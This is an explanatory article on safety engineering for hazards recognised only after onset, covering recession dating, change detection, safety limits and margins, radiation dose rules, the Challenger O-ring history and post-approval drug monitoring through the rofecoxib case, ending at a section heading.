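# Safety engineering for hazards that can only be recognised after they occur

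## What is a hazard that can only be recognised after it occurs?

Safety engineering is the practice of designing and running dangerous processes so that they do not harm people. Most of its rules involve measuring a quantity, such as the pressure in a vessel, and stopping the process when that quantity reaches a limit engineers have set. This does not work for some hazards, because nobody can establish that the dangerous process has begun until some of its consequences have arrived. Recessions in the United States are a well-documented example, because a standing committee dates each one and publishes its reasons.

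### How economists date a recession

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, keeps the standard chronology of American business cycles. Its Business Cycle Dating Committee identifies the month in which economic activity peaked, after which a recession begins, and the month of the trough, in which the recession ends. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still listed the trough of November 2001 as the latest turning point. *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) placed a peak in December 2007, a few weeks before the January announcement. By the time of that second announcement, the economy had been shrinking for almost a year.

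The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* calls these three criteria depth, diffusion and duration, and lets an extreme value on one make up for a weaker value on another. Members study monthly data on income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, along with quarterly estimates of output, and have no fixed rule for weighting them.

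In 2008 these series turned down at different times. Payroll employment peaked in December 2007 and fell every month afterwards, but industrial production peaked in January 2008, and sales in manufacturing and trade didn't peak until June. Gross domestic product (GDP) fell slightly at the end of 2007, rose for two quarters and then fell slightly again. The figures available on 1 December 2008 therefore did not yet show two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which is the popular rule for identifying a recession. In *The business cycle dating process*, the committee's chair, Robert Hall, found that indicators had also turned at different times in the recession of 1990.

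NBER describes the committee's approach as "retrospective". Members wait until the statistical agencies have revised their data and they are confident that a recession has occurred. This means that the decline already on record must be enough to qualify as a recession, even if activity began to rise the day after the announcement. The committee would count such a rise as a new expansion and leave the recession in the chronology. This caution delays announcements, but since its creation in 1978 the committee has never changed a turning point it has announced.

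| Peak of activity | Committee announces the peak | Months elapsed | Recession ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 |

The recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were over before the committee announced that they had started.

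Other people can raise an alarm sooner. On 1 May 2008 the economists Irons and Bivens wrote that the expansion had "almost surely ended", and they expected the committee to date the recession from late 2007 or early 2008. Capital's *From the „I told you so” department* (2009) reprinted the passage a year later. One correct call is weak evidence of skill, since people rarely reprint forecasts of recessions that never came. But a justified alarm needs only good grounds for action, while retrospective recognition means using later events to establish that the process had begun, which usually takes longer. Jeffrey Frankel, who took part in the 2008 decision, has written that the committee's priority is "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive".

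### The terms on one timeline

A hazard is a process or condition that can cause serious harm. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction defines the term similarly in *Hazard* and includes human activities as well as natural processes. Risk also includes the likelihood and severity of that harm.

A threshold is the value beyond which a process becomes dangerous or changes course. A limit is a value that people choose, normally short of the threshold, at which they must act. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) simulated a chemical plant in which gas normally leaves a compressor at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C, and the design permits at most 120°C. Both 80°C and 120°C are limits. The threshold is the temperature at which the compressor would fail. Engineers often do not know it exactly, so Akintoye and Harrow use the design maximum in its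 place.

The onset is the moment the dangerous process begins, whether or not anyone notices, such as when a valve closes and cuts off the refrigerant that cools the gas. The detection delay is the time from onset to a justified alarm. (EEMUA, an industry association, calls this same interval "alarm response time" in its glossary entry *Alarm Response Time*, which can confuse readers of engineering documents.) The response time runs from the alarm to effective action, including the minutes in which an operator works out what is wrong. The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent the harm.

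A rescue succeeds when an alarm follows onset and the action taken in response prevents the system from reaching the point of no return. It fails when the system reaches that point before the action takes effect, sometimes even before the alarm.

A system can cross a threshold before it passes the point of no return. *Target Atmospheric CO2* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2008) defines the climate's "tipping level" as the amount of climate forcing, or imposed change in the planet's energy balance, that produces a given consequence if it lasts long enough. It defines the point of no return as a climate state from which that consequence follows even if the forcing declines. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the forcing can exceed the tipping level for a while and still fall back before the climate reaches the point of no return. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) develops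 the same idea mathematically for systems that can collapse from one stable state into another. Its model has a "breaking time", when conditions stop supporting the old state, and a later point of no return. Between the two, the system has started to tip, but people can in principle still prevent the collapse.

### Why recognition comes late

Some hazards can only be recognised after they occur because the harm takes years to appear. Asbestos, for example, causes disease decades after people breathe it in. Warming also lags behind the emissions that cause it. Using a model that couples the atmosphere to the ocean, Hansen and colleagues estimated that about a third of the surface warming from a change in greenhouse gases comes in the first few years, half in roughly 25 years and three quarters in 250. Even an accurate thermometer therefore shows only part of the warming that past emissions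 will cause.

Noise can also hide the signal. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream of random measurements whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th measurement. The shift can't be seen on a plot, but a standard method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) can detect it. For each new measurement, CUSUM calculates how many times more probable that value would be after a change than before one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total that never drops below zero. The total tends to fall back towards zero before the change and climb after it, and an alarm goes off when it reaches a chosen level.

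With that level at 2, the alarm in this one simulated run came 60 measurements after the shift, which is two months with daily measurements or one second with an instrument that takes 60 readings a second. Lowering the level to 1 would speed up detection, but it produced a false alarm at measurement 112, long before the shift. Any choice of level involves this trade-off. When false alarms must be rare, the shortest average delay that any method can achieve is inversely proportional to a measure of how far apart the "before" and "after" distributions are. For a shift in the average of bell-shaped data, that measure is half the square of the shift, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) notes that trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes a long delay, which the NBER committee has deliberately accepted.

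Better instruments would reduce the delay that noise causes, but they would help much less with an event whose definition depends on what happens next. A recession, for example, has to last or else be extraordinarily deep. Even if the committee had received complete and error-free statistics for December 2007 on the last day of that month, it could not have said whether a recession had begun, because a one-month dip followed by a recovery would have produced the same figures. It needed data from 2008 to tell the difference. Depth can shorten the wait, as it did in 2020, when the committee needed four months. Noise, in the form of data revisions and conflicting series, can also add to the delay in recognising a recession.

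Some processes have no sharp onset. UNDRR's *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017) defines a slow-onset disaster as one that emerges gradually, and gives drought, desertification and sea-level rise as examples. Each dry week differs little from the one before, so any date for the start of a drought is partly a convention. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the means of making better AI systems, might also begin this way. Detection delay is not precisely defined in such cases, because two observers can reasonably choose different starting dates. There may still be a point of no return, in which case the latest useful alarm is the one that leaves just enough time to respond before it.

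### Cases that look similar

Late recognition differs from surprise, which involves a kind of event nobody had considered. Economists had studied recessions for generations before 2007, and the committee that dates US recessions had a written definition, but nobody could establish at the time that a particular recession had started. The distinction matters because people can prepare for a danger they can describe, even if they will learn late that it has arrived.

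A sudden accident with a known limit is a different problem. People can measure the relevant quantity, and everyone agrees on the value at which to stop. Harm follows when equipment or staff fail to stop the process in time. When people ignore a visible harm, they already have the information. Hansen and colleagues noted in 2008 that alpine glaciers were retreating almost everywhere. More monitoring of those glaciers would not have supplied the missing decision to act.

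The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England was an accident with a known limit, the height of a fuel tank. Akintoye and Harrow recount that a level sensor on the tank failed, so the high-level alarm never reached the operator. An independent switch that should have shut off the incoming fuel also failed, and the tank overflowed. The hazard was recognised late, but a working sensor of an ordinary type would have given warning before any fuel escaped. The remedy for such accidents is reliable and redundant equipment.

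Building houses along a lakeshore is harder to classify, because the hazard can change category as evidence accumulates. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) models a fishery that can settle into either of two lasting conditions, one dominated by large predatory fish and the other by the smaller fish they eat. The smaller fish also eat the predators' young, which hide among fallen trees in shallow water. When owners build along the shore, fewer trees fall in, fewer young predators survive, and eventually the lake shifts to the condition dominated by smaller fish. People can see the houses from the start, but in the model the statistical warning signs rise strongly only once the shift is under way. The hazard is therefore one that people recognise late, at least until the predators have visibly declined. If officials still permit new houses after that, they are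 neglecting a known hazard.

### When an alarm helps

An alarm helps only if people can act on it in time. Write D for the detection delay, R for the response time and W for the time from onset to the point of no return. The condition is then

D + R < W.

The chemical plant shows that a hazard can fail this test even when engineers know every limit. Akintoye and Harrow divide the gap between the alarm setting and the design maximum by the rate at which the temperature, pressure or liquid level changes, then check the answer in a simulation. They measure from the alarm, so the result is W − D, the time left to respond. Industry guidance recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes. In all three failures they report, the time left was well under that. An alarm that relied on an operator could not count as protection there, which is why such plants also have systems that shut equipment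 down automatically.

Whether people can prevent a permanent change in the lake depends on how fast they can reverse the cause. In the model described in Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), if overfishing drives the shift, managers can still prevent a permanent change by cutting the catch as late as ten years after the shift begins. If building on the shore drives it, they have to start restoring the habitat at least 45 years before the shift begins, because trees take too long to grow, as Carpenter explained in Environmental Protection's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009). In that case R is larger than W, so even an instrument that detected the onset instantly would do so decades too late. These figures come from one model of one kind of lake, but the same reasoning applies to any hazard that develops faster than it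 can be remedied.

The value of W is unknown for many hazards. Hansen and colleagues call points of no return "inherently difficult to define", because the systems respond out of proportion to what pushes them. The condition is still useful for checking a safety plan. Anyone who proposes to rely on an alarm should be able to say roughly how long detection and response will take, and why they expect the point of no return to come later than that.

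People can respond in four broad ways. They can set limits that stop or slow the process at a chosen value, before it is likely to become dangerous. They can monitor the process more closely to shorten the detection delay. They can build resilience, the ability of a system to absorb, contain and recover from a failure that nobody predicted, so that a missed onset does less damage. They can also take precautions, which means acting against a possible serious harm before the evidence is conclusive and accepting that some of that action will prove unnecessary.

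## How do safety limits work, and what must be known to set one?

A safety limit defines in advance when people must act, so nobody has to judge during an emergency whether a process has become dangerous. To set the limit, people start from a value at which they expect harm and leave a margin before that value, large enough to cover what they don't know and the time they will need to respond.

### How toxicologists and engineers derive a limit

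Toxicologists usually start with animals. They give several groups different daily doses of a chemical and look for the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which is the highest dose at which they see no harm. They then divide it by uncertainty factors (UF). University of Texas at Austin's *Toxicity Assessment* gives the formula, to which assessors can add a further modifying factor:

reference dose = NOAEL ÷ (UF₁ × UF₂ × …)

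One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats show no harm at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the reference dose for people is 5 ÷ (10 × 10), or 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day. Sometimes even the lowest dose in the study does harm, so there is no NOAEL to start from. *Utilizing Uncertainty Factors in Minimal Risk Levels Derivation* (Pohl and Abadin, 1995) describes how a US health agency then divides by another 10, for a total of 1,000. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, explains that regulators can also apply further factors for studies that covered only part of an animal's life and for gaps in the data.

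The factors of ten are conventions, and Pohl and Abadin report that the agency departs from them when it knows enough about a chemical. The starting point is also uncertain. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a group of ten animals will show no harm about 35% of the time. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced the term "safety factor" with "uncertainty factor" because it wanted less value-laden language. The new term is also more accurate, since the division allows for ignorance and can't guarantee safety.

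Engineers who control a physical process often know the threshold better, so they can subtract specific amounts. Their trip point is the reading at which a shutdown begins:

trip point = threshold − (rate of rise × response time) − measurement error

Suppose a vessel fails at a pressure of 100 units. A fault raises the pressure by 2 units a minute, a shutdown takes 10 minutes to work, and the gauge can be wrong by 5 units. The trip point, the gauge reading that triggers the shutdown, is 100 − (2 × 10) − 5 = 75. In the worst case, the true pressure is 80 when the gauge shows 75, and it rises by another 20 to reach 100 just as the shutdown takes effect. A careful engineer would set the trip point a little lower, but this would also cause more shutdowns of processes that were in no danger.

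Nuclear engineers do this calculation in stages. The automation engineers' society ISA (2000) advises them to choose setpoints that end a dangerous excursion before the plant exceeds its safety limits. They first analyse possible accidents to find an "analytical limit" for each critical quantity. That analysis doesn't normally allow for instrument error, as B&W explains in the method for its mPower reactor, so engineers account for it separately. Instruments also drift with age, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* covers maintenance as well as the original calculation. In a separate draft guide, NRC staff warned that setpoint errors could let plants operate outside their permitted limits.

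Subtraction works when the quantity rises steadily. If it grows exponentially, the formula becomes a division:

limit = threshold ÷ 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 4 months and a total delay of 8 months, the quantity doubles twice before anyone's action takes effect, so the limit must be a quarter of the threshold. A delay of 12 months would lower it to an eighth. The total delay includes the time people take to notice that the quantity has passed the limit, which can be long when measurements are noisy. A limit at a quarter of the threshold is hard to defend in practice, because people have to stop a process that is well below the dangerous level and has done no visible harm.

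### What people need to know

These calculations depend on a measurable quantity, a known threshold, a predictable growth rate and enough time to act. Lacking any one of these undermines the limit in a different way.

When people can't measure a danger directly, they usually measure something related to it and set a limit on that. The limit protects them only while the measurement stays correlated with the danger. For example, a pressure gauge doesn't detect a crack spreading through the wall of a vessel, so the vessel can burst while the pressure is well below the trip point.

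Thresholds can remain uncertain even after decades of study. Regulators have long assumed that radiation causes cataracts only above a certain dose. The NRC acknowledges growing signs that radiation damages the eye at lower doses than scientists previously estimated, and some research suggests that there may be no threshold. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many countries follow, now uses a nominal threshold of 50 rad. An American advisory council has recommended cutting the annual limit for workers' eyes from 15 rem to 5. (Rads and rems are units of dose that are about equal for gamma rays.) The NRC considers the findings preliminary and notes that the 15-rem limit is less than half the 50-rad threshold. But a worker who received 15 rem every year would pass 50 in the fourth year, so the comparison is reassuring only if the damage doesn't build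 up.

An error in the growth rate does the most harm when growth is exponential. Suppose a response takes 8 months, and people set the limit at a quarter of the threshold because they expect the quantity to double every 4 months. If it actually doubles every 3 months, it reaches the threshold 6 months after passing the limit, and is almost 60% above the threshold when the response is complete.

Sometimes there is too little time to act for any limit to be useful. If the pressure in the earlier example rose by 12 units a minute, the trip point would be 100 − 120 − 5, or minus 25. No operating pressure would leave enough time, so engineers would need a faster shutdown or a different design. This is why the chemical plant that Akintoye and Harrow simulated couldn't rely on an operator. Under exponential growth, the formula always gives a positive number, but that number may be lower than the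 level the process has already reached.

### When regulators assume that no dose is safe

Radiation protection has to deal with a harm that may have no threshold at all. High doses kill cells and damage tissue. For most of these effects scientists have found a dose below which the harm doesn't occur, and regulators set limits with a margin below it. Cancer is different. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but doesn't make the resulting cancer more severe. For cancer, regulators use the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which the added risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero:

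added lifetime risk of fatal cancer = risk coefficient × dose

The ICRP's coefficient treats added risk as proportional to dose, at about 5% per sievert. A sievert is 100 rem, and a millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. For someone who receives 10 mSv, roughly the dose from one or two CT scans of the abdomen, the added risk is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

This formula contains no dose at which danger begins, so regulators have to decide how much risk to accept. When the NRC last overhauled its rules in 1991, it set the annual limit for workers at 5 rem (50 mSv) so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. With the ICRP's coefficient, a worker who received the full 50 mSv in one year would add about one in 400 to their lifetime risk. The public limit of 1 mSv corresponds to one in 20,000. In the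 same period, the ICRP recommended a lower limit for workers, averaging 20 mSv a year, but the NRC declined to adopt it. Both bodies used a linear model, which shows how much of the choice was a judgement about acceptable risk.

Testing the model at low doses is difficult because cancer is common. The NRC cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood. Among 100,000 people, that's 20,000 deaths. If each person received 10 mSv, the model would predict 50 more deaths, but chance alone typically moves such a count up or down by about 126. Even if researchers knew the normal death rate exactly, they would need about 2.5 million exposed people for the predicted excess to be twice the chance variation.

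Nuclear workers are among the best groups to study because they wear personal dosimeters for years and receive their doses slowly. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combined the dose records of 308,297 workers in France, Britain and the United States with death registers. The review *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis* reports the study's estimate that the death rate from solid cancers rises by 47% per gray (90% confidence interval 18% to 79%). A gray measures absorbed energy and is about equal to a sievert for gamma rays. A worker with a total of 20 milligray would therefore have a rate about 1% higher than an unexposed colleague. Leukaemia rose much faster, by 296% per gray, according to *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*. When Richardson and colleagues updated INWORKS in 2023, they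 estimated an increase of 52% per gray for solid cancers. The estimate roughly doubled when they looked only at total doses below 100 milligray, whereas a safe threshold in that range would be expected to lower it.

Other results are weaker. An earlier study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries also found an excess of cancer deaths, but the excess was not statistically significant without the Canadian workers, whose dose records were doubtful. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) followed 167,003 British workers for an average of 32 years and estimated that deaths from cancers other than leukaemia increased by 28% per sievert. Many of these workers are also in INWORKS, so the two findings aren't independent. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine*, a 2025 review, reports a 2018 assessment of the main low-dose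 studies, in which 38% gave the model strong or moderate support, another 31% gave it weak to moderate support, and the rest were inconclusive or gave none.

Critics say that regulators are extrapolating a risk nobody has observed. According to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation safety specialists, holds that effects below about 100 mSv "are not statistically different from zero". *Risk and Safety in Radiographic Utilization* reports that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine worries that fear of small doses will make patients avoid useful scans. The critics' finding is consistent with low doses being harmless, but many studies would produce the same result even if the model were right, because they are too small to detect the effect.

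A better objection uses data from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. In *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*, the blogger Jack Devanney points out that recent analyses of their cancers show risk curving upwards as dose increases. If so, a straight line drawn from the high doses will overstate the risk at low ones. Devanney also argues that cells can repair the damage when a dose arrives slowly. Regulators already allow for some of this, since the ICRP's coefficient halves the slope for low doses. An upward curve also doesn't imply a threshold. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of what a worker may receive in a year. The evidence is therefore too weak to prove that the line continues straight to zero, and even weaker for showing that any particular dose is safe.

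### The duty to reduce risk below the limit

If every dose carries some risk, a worker just under the limit is hardly safer than one just over it. Radiation regulators therefore combine limits with a duty to reduce doses further where that is reasonable. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 applies a similar duty to almost every workplace hazard. It requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers describe as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

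The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway partly collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive added rough boundaries. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above one in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. ALARP applies below those limits, down to one in a million, beyond which the Executive generally asks for nothing more.

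If a machine guard halved a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 for each of 100 workers, it would prevent 0.1 deaths on average over 20 years. If society values preventing one death at £2 million, the guard is worth £200,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it at any higher price. Under ALARP the employer must pay more than that, up to perhaps £600,000 if a court or inspector considered costs grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit. British regulators haven't fixed one ratio for all cases.

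ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is useful where an ordinary limit fails because people can apply it without knowing a threshold. They still need some estimate of how much a precaution would reduce the risk. Without one, what counts as reasonable is a matter of opinion, and American regulators are now arguing about it.

The American version for radiation is "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the LNT model and to consider fixed limits instead. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. On 15 July 2026 the NRC published a proposed rule that would keep the LNT model but drop ALARA. The agency had considered a "go/no-go" system, which would treat any dose below a fixed limit as acceptable, but concluded that the science didn't support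 one for cancer. It also found no alternative to LNT that was ready for use in regulation.

The NRC objects that companies following ALARA don't know when they have done enough. It found that they differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose and generally spend far more than its benchmark. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers to stay below 55 miles an hour and also to drive "as slow as reasonably achievable". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that without ALARA companies would lose their incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports both arguments.

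The NRC would replace ALARA with specific protective measures required at set doses below the limit, with stricter measures as a worker's dose approaches it. The main dose limits would not change, but companies could exceed the annual limit for some workers if they kept to a cap over several years, and could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. The NRC estimates that the American nuclear industry would save about $9.5 million a year, which is small for an industry of its size. According to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, Nieh expects little change at existing reactors and more benefit for companies designing small new ones. The comment period ended on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect early in 2027.

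The speed-limit comparison is more convincing as a criticism of vague rules than as a defence of the new ones. A clear set of steps would help designers, and the old duty may well have led to waste. But under the model the NRC has kept, a dose of 4 rem carries twice the risk of a dose of 2, and the NRC would no longer expressly require a company to cut a worker's dose from 4 rem to 2 whenever it reasonably could.

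### Planetary boundaries and uncertain thresholds

Another way to set a limit without knowing the threshold is to estimate a range in which it probably lies and put the limit at the cautious end. In *A safe operating space for humanity* (2009), Johan Rockström and colleagues did this for nine global processes, including climate change, species loss and freshwater use, and called the resulting limits planetary boundaries. For carbon dioxide they chose 350 parts per million, a level that Hansen and colleagues had also recommended. A 2015 revision by Will Steffen and colleagues gave a range of uncertainty from 350 to 450. The concentration passed 350 in the late 1980s and is now above 420.

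The gap between boundary and threshold is also supposed to give societies time to react. At a recent pace of roughly 2.5 parts per million a year, carbon dioxide would take 40 years to rise from 350 to 450. That is a short time in which to replace the world's energy system, and carbon dioxide has already risen through most of that range. The margin has to cover the time needed to respond as well as uncertainty about the threshold.

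Critics question whether some of these thresholds exist. In a 2012 review for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, Ted Nordhaus and colleagues argued that six of the nine processes have no global threshold, including land use, nitrogen pollution and fresh water, where the harm is mostly local and varies by place. Rockström and colleagues had already acknowledged that they knew of no global threshold for some processes, but argued that gradual damage in many regions could still add up to a global problem, or weaken the natural systems that keep other processes within bounds.

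That answer justifies concern about nitrogen, but it doesn't show that any particular amount is the safe limit. The ecologist William Schlesinger warned in a 2009 commentary that a boundary could even encourage harm, because people might feel free to pollute until they reached it. If damage increases steadily with no threshold, a duty to keep reducing pollution fits the problem better than a single limit.

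### How repeated survival loosened a limit

A limit can also fail because the people who run a process gradually stop treating it as a limit. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its solid rocket boosters were made of segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint between segments kept hot gas from escaping. The designers didn't intend the gas to damage the rings at all.

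After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. They ran tests and calculations, concluded that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and accepted erosion within that margin. More damage followed on later flights. In January 1985 gas blew past the first ring in a joint, and in April a first ring failed to seal and the second one eroded. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches and waived it for every flight that followed.

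The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that engineers and managers followed the official procedures, contrary to the common view that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. They analysed each new sign of damage, found a reason to consider it acceptable, and then used that damage as the standard for judging the next sign. In her view, schedule pressure mattered mainly because it shaped what everyone regarded as normal. Her account explains the earlier years better than the final year before the accident, when some engineers were plainly alarmed. Roger Boisjoly, who worked for the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed joint could cause a catastrophe.

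NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded a ring by only a third of the depth at which it would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning in his appendix to the commission's report, writing that erosion was "a clue that something was wrong". A margin is meaningful when engineers understand the process that reduces it, but NASA's engineers didn't know why the erosion varied from flight to flight.

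The record of safe returns was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's 25th. Even if all 24 earlier flights had faced identical conditions, their success would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of disaster of up to 12% per flight. But conditions varied, and the commission found damage on every earlier flight whose joints had been colder than 65°F (18°C) at launch, but on only a few of the warmer ones.

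On the evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C). They had taken that number from the coldest previous launch. They hadn't measured the temperature at which the rings would stop sealing, so they couldn't show whether 53°F was above it, or by how much. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation on those grounds, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

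## How late does monitoring recognise a hazard that has begun?

The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger could not rule out a 12% chance of disaster per flight. The same reasoning applies whenever people watch for a harm and have not yet seen it. Drug regulators use it routinely because they must judge new medicines on the experience of a few thousand patients. Their records are also good enough for others to work out later when a harm began and when someone could have noticed it.

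### What it means to have seen no harm

If a harm strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing gives the "rule of three":

upper 95% bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

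A trial of that size will probably miss a harm that strikes one patient in 10,000. The chance of seeing even one case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 26%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 patients. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer the harm.

The rule gives a ceiling on how common a reaction is, which people can mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule for side effects found only after a drug goes on sale, which can make a reaction look more common than it is. With 300 trial patients, for example, the ceiling is 1 in 100 however rare the reaction is.

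Many harms also occur without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 cases were expected in a group of that size even without the drug, so the study needed a comparison group.

Heart attacks are common enough that an increase caused by a drug can be hard to detect. If 1% of patients have one each year and a drug raises that to 2%, a trial would need to follow about 2,300 patients in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug raised the rate only to 1.2%, the trial would need about 43,000 in each group.

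### How regulators watch a drug after approval

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers can report suspected reactions to it. The World Health Organization collects such reports from more than 100 countries in a database called VigiBase. The reports don't include the number of people who took the drug without a reaction, so analysts can't calculate a rate of harm from them. Instead, they use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reactions reported for one drug with the mix reported for all the others.

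Suppose 4% of reports about a new drug mention heart attacks (20 of 500), compared with 1% of reports about other drugs (1,000 of 100,000). The ratio is 4. A ratio based on one or two reports could easily be due to chance, so a common method pulls such ratios towards 1 and then calculates a cautious lower bound for the adjusted ratio. Analysts treat a lower bound of 2 or more as a signal worth investigating.

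Doctors report fewer than a tenth of serious drug reactions, by one common estimate. This underreporting affects the ratio because it is uneven. Doctors are especially unlikely to report a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis, because it has so many other possible causes. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of heart attacks and painkillers, makes this point about the early 2000s. Spontaneous reports therefore work better for strange or rare illnesses than for common ones.

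Health records avoid this problem because doctors enter the prescription and the heart attack whether or not they suspect a connection. Analysts can also test the records repeatedly as data accumulate, but each test raises the chance of at least one false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, that chance is about 14% after five tests and 25% after twenty.

Sequential tests correct for repeated checking. For a drug that might cause heart attacks, analysts calculate after each batch of data how much more probable the observed number of heart attacks would be if the drug were harmful than if it were harmless. They raise an alarm when this ratio passes a level high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over the whole period. One version, MaxSPRT, uses whatever increase in risk best fits the data so far, so analysts don't have to guess its size beforehand. *Signal Detection and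 Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial run by Brown and colleagues on six years of records from about eight million members of American health plans. The method found known harms for four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two antihistamines that served as controls. This is encouraging, but Brown and colleagues already knew which harms to look for.

### The withdrawal of rofecoxib

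Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how long recognition can take when the harm is a common one. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 20 May 1999. It appealed mainly because it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. More than 80 million people had used it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

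The first strong evidence of danger came from a trial called VIGOR, which Merck ran to test rofecoxib's effect on the stomach. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach damage, but 0.5% of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. The FDA received these results in June 2000.

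The trial had no placebo group, so the difference could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The trial's investigators favoured the second explanation, but naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to account for the whole difference. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found that its users had only about 14% fewer heart attacks.

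The FDA added a warning about heart attacks and strokes to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale. A second trial, APPROVe, settled whether rofecoxib raised the risk. Merck had designed it to test whether the drug prevented bowel polyps, using a placebo for comparison. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the results for 2,586 patients in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. Of those on rofecoxib, 46 had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo. Allowing for time spent in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

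An outside board reviewed the safety data periodically, but the trial had no formal rule for when to stop. It ended on 30 September 2004, about two months before it was due to finish. The two groups had similar rates of these events for the first 18 months, so a shorter trial of the same size might not have shown a difference.

### When could the risk have been known?

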